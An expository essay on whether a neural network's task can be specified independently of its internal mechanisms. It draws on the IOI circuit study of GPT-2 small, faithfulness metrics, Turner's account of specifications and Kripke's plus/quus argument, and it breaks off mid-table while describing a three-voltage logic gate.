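# Whether a model's task can be specified independently of its internal mechanisms

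## What a task, a benchmark and a circuit are

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the internals of trained neural networks to find out how they produce their outputs. Developers choose a network's architecture, training data and training procedure, but they don't design its inner workings by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough, and researchers then have to work out what those numbers do together.

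Researchers in this field usually start by naming a task, such as adding two numbers or finishing a sentence with the right name, and then look for the internal parts of the model that perform it. If the task is well defined before anyone looks inside the model, an answer is right or wrong regardless of which parts produced it, and identifying those parts is a separate discovery. If it isn't, some of what researchers report finding may come from how they defined the task. Benchmark scores raise a related worry, since a model can give the expected answers by a method that has little to do with the ability the benchmark is named after.

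### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the dominant design for language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. Between input and output, each token position has a list of numbers that starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each component reads from these lists, computes something and adds the result back in. Researchers call these lists the residual stream. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream as the sum of the initial encoding and everything the components have added so far. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can remove or swap one and see what changes later in the network.

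The two main kinds of component are attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then copies in a transformed blend of their information, drawn mostly from the positions with high weights. Researchers say that the head "attends" to those positions. An MLP block works on one position at a time and transforms the information already there. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. It is tiny compared with the systems of 2026, which makes it convenient to study. Researchers label its heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

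A mechanism is the set of internal parts and steps by which a network produces a behaviour. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim produces the network's behaviour on a task. The definition of a circuit therefore includes the word "task", which people use for several different things.

### Four meanings of "the task"

A competent reader would complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes IOI as among the most studied tasks in the field.

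"The IOI task" might mean an ability, something like keeping track of who gives what to whom, or a function that pairs every input of a certain sort with the correct output. It might also mean a dataset of sentences of that sort with their answers, or a score that summarizes how a model did.

Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, drew much the same distinctions for language research in general. Schlangen defines a task as a mapping from inputs to outputs that has to fit a description in words. The description is usually informal and relies on notions it does not define, such as "translation". A dataset gives examples of the mapping, and it can be inadequate even when every example is correct. For instance, accurate captions for photographs of only giraffes are a poor sample of image description. A dataset is also inadequate if a model can do well on it without information that the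 task plainly needs. Schlangen imagines a set of questions about pictures in which statements are true if and only if they mention giraffes, so a model could score well without the pictures.

It is trivially true that a task involves the ability to do that task. Schlangen puts more value on claims that could be false, such as the claim that a task involves working out the grammatical structure of a sentence.

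A task specification defines which outputs are correct for each input in a stated range. The correctness condition is the requirement an output must meet to be correct for a given input. A benchmark is a finite set of scored test items used as a proxy for the task.

A model's score on a task also depends on the scoring method. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced IOI in *Interpretability in the Wild* and found that GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. That figure ignores every other word the model might produce; the average probability of the right name was only 49%. Mueller and colleagues let the model generate its most likely continuation and measured an accuracy of 92%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. The prompts also differed across these studies, so the scoring method may not explain all of the variation.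 Any claim about how good GPT-2 small is at IOI therefore has to specify the prompts and the alternatives that the right name has to beat.

Researchers who study circuits rarely write down a specification of the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe their tasks as human-defined concepts that are "not formally specified"; datasets of input-output pairs stand in for them. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the usual procedure in five steps. Researchers choose a task the model can do and a dataset for it, divide the network into components, use interventions to find the components that matter, work out by trial and error what each one does, and test the resulting circuit as a whole.

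### How researchers found the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues built their dataset from 15 sentence templates, filling the slots at random from a list of 100 English first names and hand-made lists of places and objects. They used each template with the first two names in either order, so a model that always picked the first name would fail. They measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size on a single sentence means the model gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

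The researchers also needed sentences without the task, so they kept the templates but put in three unrelated names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Paul gave an apple to". These sentences are still grammatical, but no name repeats and no single answer stands out. The researchers first used them for ablation, which means removing a component's contribution. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over contrasting sentences from the same template. Setting the output to zero had given noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average. Averaging removes information that varies between sentences, such as which name a head is passing on, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that the head is passing on a name.

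The choice of contrast partly determines the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the contrasting sentence replaces a name with a random one, the model is tested on choosing the right name over a random name, which is different from producing the right name.

The contrasting sentences also supplied the material for patching, in which a researcher replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another chosen input. The version that Wang and colleagues devised, path patching, tests one route through the network at a time:

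1. Run the network on an IOI sentence and on its contrasting partner, and store all the values.
2. Run the IOI sentence again with one head's output taken from the partner and every other head frozen at its original value. Record what now arrives at a chosen destination, such as the final logits or the input of a later head.
3. Run the IOI sentence once more, changing only the value at that destination, and read off the logit difference.

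A large drop means that the route carries something on which the right answer depends.

The researchers worked backwards from the output. Patching the direct routes from each head to the logits identified heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which they named Name Movers. At the end of the sentence, these heads attend mostly to the right name, with an average attention weight of 0.59, and a separate test of their parameters showed that they copy whatever name they attend to. Another round of patching found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that direct the Name Movers to Mary and away from John, and a further round traced these back to earlier heads that detect the repetition of "John". The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

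| Group | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, on the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
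| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | As a group, take over when the Name Movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues summarize the main steps of this as an algorithm: find the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

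Some of the findings don't fit that summary well. Ablating all three Name Movers together reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. The circuit excludes the MLP blocks, yet ablating all of them after the first layer made the model give the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. So the circuit's 26 heads depend on the MLP blocks to perform the task.

The final tests had mixed results. With the heads outside the circuit ablated, the average logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. Each of the 26 heads made a measurable difference in at least one test. But a circuit that includes everything relevant should also respond as the full model does when researchers ablate some of its heads, and a deliberate search found sets of heads for which the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart. The result is also limited to these templates,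 and Rai and colleagues later found that rewording the sentences can change the circuit.

### The faithfulness formula

The figure of 87% is a measure of faithfulness: how much of the full model's behaviour on the task survives when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Later studies, among them those of Mueller and colleagues and Rai and colleagues, add a floor to the calculation:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

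Here m is the chosen score, usually the average logit difference. G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with all components ablated.

Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 3.3. The circuit has regained 2.8 of the 3.5 points lost to ablation, so its faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. A circuit that scored 4.7 would have a faithfulness of 1.2, which might happen if it left out heads, like the Negative Name Movers, that push against the right answer. A circuit that scored 0.15, below the fully ablated model, would have a faithfulness of −0.1. If the fully ablated model scored 2.0 instead of 0.5, the faithfulness of the circuit that scored 3.3 would drop from 0.8 to 0.65, even though neither the circuit nor the full model had changed. Faithfulness figures have proved sensitive to how researchers ablate and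 what they measure.

The formula compares a circuit with a model but compares neither with the specification, so a model that does a task badly can still have a perfectly faithful circuit.

### Satisfying a specification and realising one

A network satisfies a specification if it gives the outputs that the specification defines as correct, by whatever means. Even a table of stored answers would satisfy it if the table covered the stated range of inputs. A network realises a specification if it produces those outputs through internal steps that correspond to what the specification requires. Software engineers often encounter this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* notes that many different algorithms can solve the problem that one specification poses, and that all of them are equally valid.

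Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) define "correspond" in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. For them, an explanation consists of an algorithm (the "what") and a place in the network where it runs (the "where"), joined by a mapping that translates the network's internal values into the algorithm's variables. The mapping is consistent if running the network a step forward and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm a step forward.

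The algorithm described in the IOI study has a variable for which name is repeated. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four S-Inhibition heads with the outputs those heads give when Mary and John swap roles, without changing the sentence itself. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". This is as expected if those heads hold the variable and later parts of the network use it, whereas a table of stored answers has no such variable to overwrite.

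The specification "output the indirect object" mentions no steps for the network's steps to correspond to. It gains them only if someone rewrites it as a procedure (find the names, drop the repeated one, output the rest). A specification is therefore more demanding to realise the more procedure its author puts into it.

### Three questions in one

Asking whether a task can be specified independently of mechanism involves three questions, and an answer to one doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

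For ordinary software, it seems easy to state what makes an answer correct without mentioning mechanisms. The philosopher Raymond Turner, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, says that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact", meaning that if the two disagree, the artefact is at fault. A description, by contrast, has to be revised if the system turns out to be different. It is less clear whether an interpretability researcher has written a specification or a description. OpenAI trained GPT-2 small to predict the next token of ordinary text, and nobody built it to identify indirect objects.

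Behaviour alone may not show which specification a model satisfies, because any finite set of tests fits many specifications. On the original IOI templates, "the indirect object" and "the name that occurs only once" always pick out the same person. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" makes both names occur twice, so the second description no longer picks anyone out. When Wang and colleagues did this, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence was about John. More tests can therefore rule out specifications, but they may still reveal nothing about which one a network realises. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a network with internal loops and a simple chain without them, which both give the same outputs for the same inputs at a chosen delay. No number of trials that only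 set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

Researchers usually name a task before they look for a circuit, and philosophers of science have a reason for that order. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a mechanism is a set of parts and activities that together produce some phenomenon, and that the search for one typically begins by describing the phenomenon. But a description of what a network does on some inputs doesn't specify what it ought to do, and that description might be enough to pick out a circuit.

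There are three main answers in the literature. One is that the specification is an outside norm, which people set and a network meets or fails to meet regardless of its internal mechanisms. Another is that researchers should split or merge their task labels according to the mechanisms they find. Sharkey and colleagues point in this direction when they suggest learning the division into tasks instead of assuming it. The third is that the answer depends on the purpose of the explanation. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that the best way to divide a network into parts may differ between someone who wants to control its outputs and someone who wants to detect deception.

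## Arguments about where correctness comes from

Ordinary programming gives the clearest support for the idea that a specification is an outside norm. *Computational Intention* (Turner, 2020) discusses a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. This definition of the divisor is mathematical and mentions no machine. In Turner's view, it becomes a specification only when someone decides that a particular program has to comply with it.

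Turner's program uses Euclid's method. It divides the first number by the second and keeps the remainder. If the remainder isn't zero, it divides the second number by the remainder, and it goes on like this until nothing is left over. The last number it divided by is the answer. For 48 and 18 the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. The program is correct if

for all x, y and z: P(x, y, z) → Gcd(x, y, z)

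where P(x, y, z) means that the program outputs z for the inputs x and y, and Gcd(x, y, z) means that z is their greatest common divisor. Remainders don't come into this condition. A program that tried every number from 18 downwards would meet it too. So would a program that never output anything, because the condition restricts only the outputs that appear.

Turner then imagines someone who finds the same program on a piece of paper and doesn't know the language. This person runs it on some pairs of numbers and concludes that it computes greatest common divisors. The logical condition is the same as before, but the definition is now a theory about the program. If the program outputs 9 for 48 and 18, the finder has to change the theory, whereas a programmer who had promised a client greatest common divisors would have to change the program. A theory can also become a standard, a change Turner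 describes with Wittgenstein's phrase "hardened into a rule". Developers, for example, often begin with a theory of what their clients want, revise it after interviews and then adopt it as the standard for the software.

Interpretability researchers use task descriptions both as specifications and as theories of what a model does. For instance, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher far more often than usual on the IOI sentences in which Mary's name also occurred twice. The model made mistakes on those sentences if "output the indirect object" is a specification, but if it is a theory, the theory is false for those sentences and the model did nothing wrong.

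Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, replies to Turner that programs need not have purposes. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, had already asked whether an algorithm's purpose in the world is part of what it is, or whether its internal steps are enough to characterize it. Euclid's method is the same series of divisions regardless of who runs it or why. Turner could agree and still hold that an output of 9 isn't a mistake unless someone wants a greatest common divisor.

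The meaning of "specification" is also less settled than Turner's example suggests. Partridge and Galton (1995), in *The Specification of 'Specification'*, found several overlapping meanings in use and no agreed one that survived close scrutiny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computer science, Turner himself treats the fixed specification as an idealization. Developers revise specifications that turn out to be too expensive, physically impossible or untrue to what the clients wanted. In the last case, they are judging the specification itself against the clients' intentions.

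### The argument from error

If a network's mechanism alone determined its specification, then on the simplest version of this view, the network could never make an error. Let f(x) be the network's output for input x, and let S(x) be the set of outputs that count as correct. The network makes an error on x when f(x) is not in S(x). But if the network ought to do whatever its mechanism makes it do, S(x) contains only f(x), so f(x) is always in S(x).

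According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computer science, the philosopher of technology Peter Kroes raises this problem for theories that equate an artefact's function with its actual physical capacities. On such a theory, a kettle that can't heat water never had the function of boiling it, so it can't be a broken kettle.

This argument defeats only the simplest version, and a mechanism might fix a specification less directly. Someone could propose, for example, that a network's specification is the simplest function that agrees with at least 99% of its outputs. If a network gets 9,999 out of 10,000 sums right but answers 155 to 77 + 88, its specification would presumably be addition, and 155 would be an error. However, the 99% threshold and the measure of simplicity aren't parts of the network. Someone chose them, and a threshold of 100% would have made 155 correct.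 A defender of independence needs a more general argument to rule out other indirect proposals like this one.

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke provided one in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that 5 would have been the right answer, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

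x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both functions. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but questions which function you meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic allows you perfect access to every fact about your past behaviour and state of mind, and challenges you to name the one that makes it true that you meant plus. This challenge distinguishes Kripke's problem from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's related riddle about which predictions past evidence supports.

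The problem can be restated for a network that takes two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and outputs a whole number from 0 to 198. Its developers test it on all 3,249 (57 × 57) pairs in which both numbers are below 57, and it gives the sum each time. The other 6,751 pairs are untested, and each has 199 possible outputs, so the number of functions that fit all the tests is 199 to the power of 6,751, which has about 15,500 digits. These functions include both plus and quus.

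The network's past outputs fit both addition and quus. A natural next step is to appeal to its dispositions, meaning what it would output if asked. Researchers have an advantage over Kripke's sceptic, who was dealing with a person, because they can run the network on the other 6,751 pairs. If it answers 125 to 68 + 57, quus does not correctly describe its behaviour.

Kripke's sceptic can answer this by moving the threshold, so that a new version of quus differs from plus only for numbers too large for the person ever to add. Such a function always exists, because a person's dispositions are finite and plus has infinitely many cases. For a network, the threshold can be just beyond the longest input it accepts. Stating a range of inputs avoids this difficulty but limits what can be claimed. Over the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, the network computes exactly one function, and anyone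 can list its values. But the list doesn't support the claim that the network has learned to add in general.

Systematic mistakes are also hard to explain in terms of dispositions, even over a finite range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who never carries and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that this person means addition but does it wrong. But if dispositions determine meaning, the person means a function computed without carrying, and 28 is correct.

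Kripke's main objection to explaining meaning by dispositions is that someone's dispositions determine what they will answer, not what they should answer given that they mean addition by "plus". Philosophers disagree about how normative meaning is, and some deny that it creates any obligations. Hardly anyone denies the weaker claim that a meaningful word has correct and incorrect uses. That claim is enough here, because a specification can sort a network's outputs into right and wrong without the network being under any obligation.

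### Attempts to rescue dispositions

Simon Blackburn replied to Kripke that ordinary dispositions are unlimited too. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before it got there. In the same way, a person might be disposed to give the sum of two enormous numbers. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could still be the same sort of object on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. With a brain like that, the person might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean they have the potential to do so now.

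Kripke thought that nobody knows what such an enlarged person would do. In passages that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* quotes, he suggests that extra brain matter might lead the person "to go insane" or to follow a rule like quus. Stipulating that the enlarged person carries out their original intentions would assume what the sceptic questions. In *How (not) to think about idealisation and ceteris paribus-laws*, Kowalenko defends the dispositional view on this point by arguing that critics have misunderstood scientific idealizations, which aren't meant to approximate how agents actually behave.

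Jared Warren's more recent proposal is meant to allow for mistakes. According to Warren, Jones means addition if, in normal situations, she is stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases. Normal situations exclude drink, exhaustion and other things that interfere with thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Jones might still mean some function like quus and be making a mistake whenever she gives the sum. To exclude every such function, the definition of "normal" would have to include the condition that she means addition.

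Trained networks make this proposal look worse, because their mistakes seldom come from anything like drunkenness. A network may answer 28 to 19 + 19 every time, on faultless hardware, by computing exactly as its parameters determine. If it never carries, its stable disposition in normal conditions is to add without carrying, so 28 would count as correct under Warren's test.

### Whether an internal algorithm selects plus

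Suppose interpretability researchers look inside the network and find that it does column addition. It adds the last digits, stores a carry if the result is 10 or more, and adds the carry to the next column. This might seem to show that the network computes plus. *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser, 2012) presented Kripke's case to a general audience, and several readers with programming experience replied that anyone who inspects the machine's logic gates can tell whether it adds or quadds.

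A device that quadds, giving the sum when both inputs are below 57 and 5 otherwise, needs some part that compares its inputs with 57, and a researcher can check whether the network has one. David Lewis had argued similarly about people that nothing in a person constitutes an intention to treat large numbers differently, and that quadding is "worse by a disjunction" than adding. Researchers who look inside the network can therefore rule out many functions that fit the tests and predict answers that nobody has checked.

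Column addition also weakens the objection from finite capacity. A device that reads digits from right to left needs to remember only whether it is carrying, so it can add numbers of any length with just two states, provided that it keeps running. According to *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016), which draws on a transcript, Kripke explained in a 1984 lecture that machines with a fixed amount of memory can add numbers of unlimited size but can't multiply them. So multiplication is the better example for an argument that relies on finite memory.

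One of Kripke's two answers to the reply about algorithms is that an algorithm's instructions can themselves be interpreted in different ways. Suppose you say that you add by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic asks how you know that by "count" you didn't mean "quount", which gives an odd result for large heaps. Any further instruction that explains "count" raises the same question. This answer works less well against a network than against a person, because a network doesn't have to interpret an instruction to run.

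The other answer, which does apply to networks, concerns breakdown. Real machines have parts that stick, melt or wear out, so none computes addition or multiplication perfectly. Burgess illustrates this with "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers below some enormous limit N and zero otherwise. A physical calculator will fail long before it reaches N, so we can't tell from its actual outputs whether it was built to multiply or nultiply. We can't settle this by asking what it would have output if it hadn't malfunctioned, because malfunctioning isn't a physical property that the calculator has on its own. It malfunctions as a multiplier or as a nultiplier, and we have to know already which it is supposed to be to know which verdict matters. We seldom notice this because we know why people make calculators, but if one fell from the sky, we couldn't work out which function it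 was meant to compute by examining its gears and wires.

An everyday version doesn't require enormous numbers. A computer that stores each number in eight bits can represent only 0 to 255, and if it discards the final carry, 200 + 100 comes out as 44. In accounting software that would be a serious bug. In a program that deliberately counts in cycles of 256, it is the correct answer. The circuit is the same in both. (A separate difficulty is that one device can compute two different functions at once, depending on which voltage stands for 1.)

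A defender of mechanism could borrow more from Lewis and say that some functions are more natural than others, regardless of what anyone thinks, and that a device computes the most natural function that roughly fits its behaviour. Boghossian doubts that a single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Burgess describes his response to the idea as an "incredulous stare". Even if naturalness rules out quus, it may not help with more common mistakes. Adding each column and ignoring carries is arguably a simpler function than addition, so for a network that answers 28 to 19 + 19, the most natural function might be the wrong one.

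A network's internal algorithm therefore explains its output but doesn't make that output correct. A researcher who traces the answer 28 to a missing carry knows exactly how the network produced it, but still calls it a mistake because the network was supposed to add.

### Kripke's problem and the evaluation of language models

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to language models. The training data correspond to your past sums. A model's success on those data, or on a finite set of unfamiliar examples, doesn't establish that it has acquired the rule for further cases. Barman and colleagues conclude that held-out accuracy isn't sufficient evidence of a general ability.

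Barman and colleagues consider several replies to the sceptic. One is that training gives the model a disposition that covers new inputs. The sceptic answers that this disposition could be for plus or for quus. Another reply is that researchers can build in a bias towards the right rule. Barman and colleagues accept that transformers can in principle carry out any computable procedure, but deny that this gives them a general ability to follow rules or learn new ones.

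The reply closest to Kripke's own solution appeals to shared practice. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents that solution, no private fact makes it true that a speaker means plus. Other people may say that she means plus if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases, and they correct her when she goes wrong. Barman and colleagues point out that a benchmark offers a model less than a community offers a speaker, because a benchmark only records past judgments about fixed cases and can't respond to new ones. They add that a community's practice settles which answer is correct but not which capacity produced it.

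Their experiments include addition with numbers longer than any in the training data. Accuracy was nearly perfect at the trained lengths and collapsed beyond them. Six methods from earlier research, meant to build in helpful biases, often extended the range over which models succeeded, but none removed the sudden drop. The researchers think the plus/quus problem predicts this result.

That seems too strong. Kripke's argument doesn't predict failure, because it applies equally to someone who gets every sum right. The collapse is good empirical evidence that these models hadn't learned a procedure that works at any length. It counts as a failure only because the researchers had already decided that the task was addition. They acknowledge this when they say they took their tests from areas where the intended extension "can be specified independently".

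Barman and colleagues propose that evaluators also test abstraction and recursion. In one test, they paired each of 214 arithmetic word problems with a variant that has the same structure but a different story and quantities. The model has to write down the general function behind the original and then apply it to the numbers in the variant. A correct formula is better evidence than a correct answer because it also determines the answers for cases nobody has listed. This evidence wouldn't satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who would ask what the plus sign in the formula means.

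### Five candidate standards for a trained network

If the mechanism doesn't supply the standard of correctness, something else has to. For a trained network, the candidates include the designers' intentions, the training objective, the training data, selection during training, and users' purposes.

The standard of correctness for a calculator most obviously comes from its designers' intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* extends this idea to language models, arguing that their outputs can be true or false because their programmers intended them to produce true sentences relevant to people's queries. Kripke's sceptic can ask what made it the case that a calculator's designers meant addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computer science observes that if the answer is some state of their brains, then the brain becomes the physical device whose function we need to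 explain. Turner responds by placing the content of the specification in a public definition. People show that they intend the definition as a specification by using it to decide whether the device works.

Training data might instead connect a model's words to the intentions of the people who wrote the text. Steffen Koch holds that names in a model's output refer, through a chain of communication, to whatever those people used them to refer to. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects this view. Koch's view explains how a model could talk about a person its designers had never heard of, but it doesn't explain which writers were right when they disagreed.

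In a neural network, the nearest equivalent to a biological function comes from selection by training. Burgess distinguishes two senses of "function", what a thing does and what it is for. An artificial heart is for pumping blood because its inventor designed it to do that. Burgess thinks a natural heart, which evolved by natural selection, has a function only in the first sense. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan disagree. On their view, a heart is for pumping because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping, so a heart that can't pump is defective. By analogy, a part of a network would be for whatever effect led training to strengthen it. *Solving Kripke/Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Paradox* combines Millikan's ideas with several others in a functional account of dispositions, meant to deal with both finitude and error.

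The philosopher Jeff Buechner, whose exposition of Kripke Feser summarizes, objects that for any program natural selection might have given us, there is another with equal survival value. For trained networks one can prove a version of this. Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the average loss

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ, yᵢ), tᵢ)

where n is the number of examples, f_θ(xᵢ, yᵢ) is the network's output for one pair of numbers, tᵢ is the answer in the training data, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. If all the training numbers are below 57, every tᵢ is the same whether the data came from plus or from quus. L(θ) is then the same for every setting of the parameters, and so is every adjustment that training makes. The network may still end up answering 125 to 68 + 57, because of its architecture or starting point, but training can't have selected it for doing so.

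A defender of biological functions can reply that training kept the part that carries because carrying produced the right answers, and that the condition about 57 adds nothing to this explanation. That is a reasonable ground for saying the part is for computing plus rather than quus, though "it carried correctly for numbers below 57" would explain the same history equally well.

The candidates can disagree even about a single sum. Suppose that a company wants a calculator and trains a network on schoolchildren's homework. The sum 19 + 19 appears ten times, seven times with the answer 38 and three times with 28. The training objective is the usual one for language models, which penalizes the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded answer. If the network gives 38 a probability of p and 28 the rest, its average loss on this sum is

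−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is about 0.61. A network that gave 38 a probability of 99% would have a loss of about 1.39, more than twice as high, even though it would be a much better calculator. The table also includes 68 + 57, which is missing from the homework.

| Source of the standard | Correct output for 19 + 19 | Correct output for 68 + 57 |
|---|---|---|
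| Designers who want a calculator | 38 | 125 |
| Training objective | 38 with probability 0.7, 28 with probability 0.3 | None given |
| Training data, if every recorded answer counts | 38 or 28 | None given |
| Selection by training | The mixture that training rewarded | Depends on how one describes what training rewarded |
| A teacher who wants examples of missed carries | 28 | 115 |

The teacher and the designers both understand arithmetic, but they want different things from the same network, and each can say exactly which outputs would be correct. This favours the third position researchers take, that the answer depends on the purpose. It also fits the independence view, because both standards are outside the mechanism.

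When a model is built only to predict text, as GPT-2 small was, its designers' intentions don't determine what counts as correct on IOI. The model best meets its training objective by matching the probabilities with which writers choose the next word, and people who write "John gave an apple to" may well continue with "the" or "his" instead of "Mary". Researchers who later studied the model set the standard that makes "Mary" the correct answer.

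### Whether a mechanism can realise correctness conditions

Even if people supply the specification, a network might have internal states that correspond to what the specification requires. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be faithful to a model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the model's.

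Explanatory faithfulness is the more demanding of the two, and it would detect an explanation that reached the right outputs by steps the network doesn't take. But like the faithfulness score for circuits, it doesn't compare the network with the specification. An explanation of a network that never carries could be perfectly faithful by both measures. To show that a network realises addition, a researcher also has to show that some internal state represents something involved in addition, such as the carry.

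Philosophers call a state of this kind a representation. Williams and colleagues define representations as internal components whose function is to carry information about something external and so drive appropriate behaviour. They separate the vehicle, such as a neuron or a pattern of activity, from its content, such as "cat". They also ask what makes the content "cat" rather than "dog" or "cat-shaped thing".

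Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their criteria for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023). A network's state must carry information about the property it supposedly represents, the network must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. The last criterion rules out mere effects such as smoke, which carries information about fire but doesn't misrepresent anything when there is no fire.

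Suppose a network adds pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Its unit c is high when the last digits add up to 10 or more, except in 19 + 19, where c stays low and the network outputs 28. The unit contains information about the carry, since its value matches whether there is one in 9,999 of the 10,000 pairs. The network also uses this information, because forcing c high during 12 + 13 changes the output from 25 to 35. In 19 + 19, c seems to misrepresent the carry.

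Suppose someone claims that c instead represents "there is a carry and the sum isn't 19 + 19". On that description, c is accurate for all 10,000 pairs. The description is contrived, but it fits the unit's behaviour better than "there is a carry" does. A researcher who says that c is wrong about 19 + 19 needs a reason to prefer the simpler content. The natural reason already refers to the task, because it is that the network is supposed to add, and a network that adds has to detect every carry.

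How later parts of the network use c doesn't determine its content. The part that handles the tens column adds one whenever c is high, whatever the digits are. That is the right way to treat a carry, but it is also the right way to treat the contrived content if 28 is the correct output for 19 + 19. Choosing between the two contents is therefore the same as choosing between two specifications for the whole network.

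Training history could also determine what c represents. Perhaps training strengthened c because it tracked carries, and the exception is a side effect. This explanation relies on facts that aren't in the finished mechanism, though it doesn't require a researcher to name a task. Suppose two networks have identical parameters, but one was trained on correct sums and the other on a table that listed 28 for 19 + 19. The unit would misrepresent the carry only in the first network. Some people will find that hard to accept, but a defender could answer that one of two physically identical banknotes can be genuine and the other counterfeit because of who printed them.

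The misrepresentation criterion presupposes a task, which is a serious problem only for someone who hoped to infer the task from the mechanism. A researcher who specifies addition in advance can use the criterion as an experimental test by forcing the state to a false value and checking whether the network gives the answer that would be right if that value were true. For example, if the state is forced to indicate a carry in 12 + 13, where there is none, a network that passes the test will answer 35.

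Wang and colleagues' experiment on the S-Inhibition heads, which switched GPT-2 small's preference to "John", has the same form. We would expect this switch whether the heads represent which name is repeated or which name to avoid. The two descriptions differ for sentences where both names occur twice, so in those cases someone has to decide what the heads should signal before calling their signal wrong.

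## Theoretical results on which algorithm a network implements

Many different mechanisms can satisfy the same specification. It also seems that one mechanism can be fully described without the description determining what it computes, as in a device described by the philosopher Oron Shagrir.

### A gate with three voltage bands

The device has two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a low, middle or high voltage. The output is high only if both inputs are high, low only if both are low, and middle in every other case. Logic gates use only 0 and 1, so treating the device as a gate means counting the middle voltage as one or the other. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so six rows cover every case.

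| Input voltages | Output voltage | Middle counts as 0 | Middle counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
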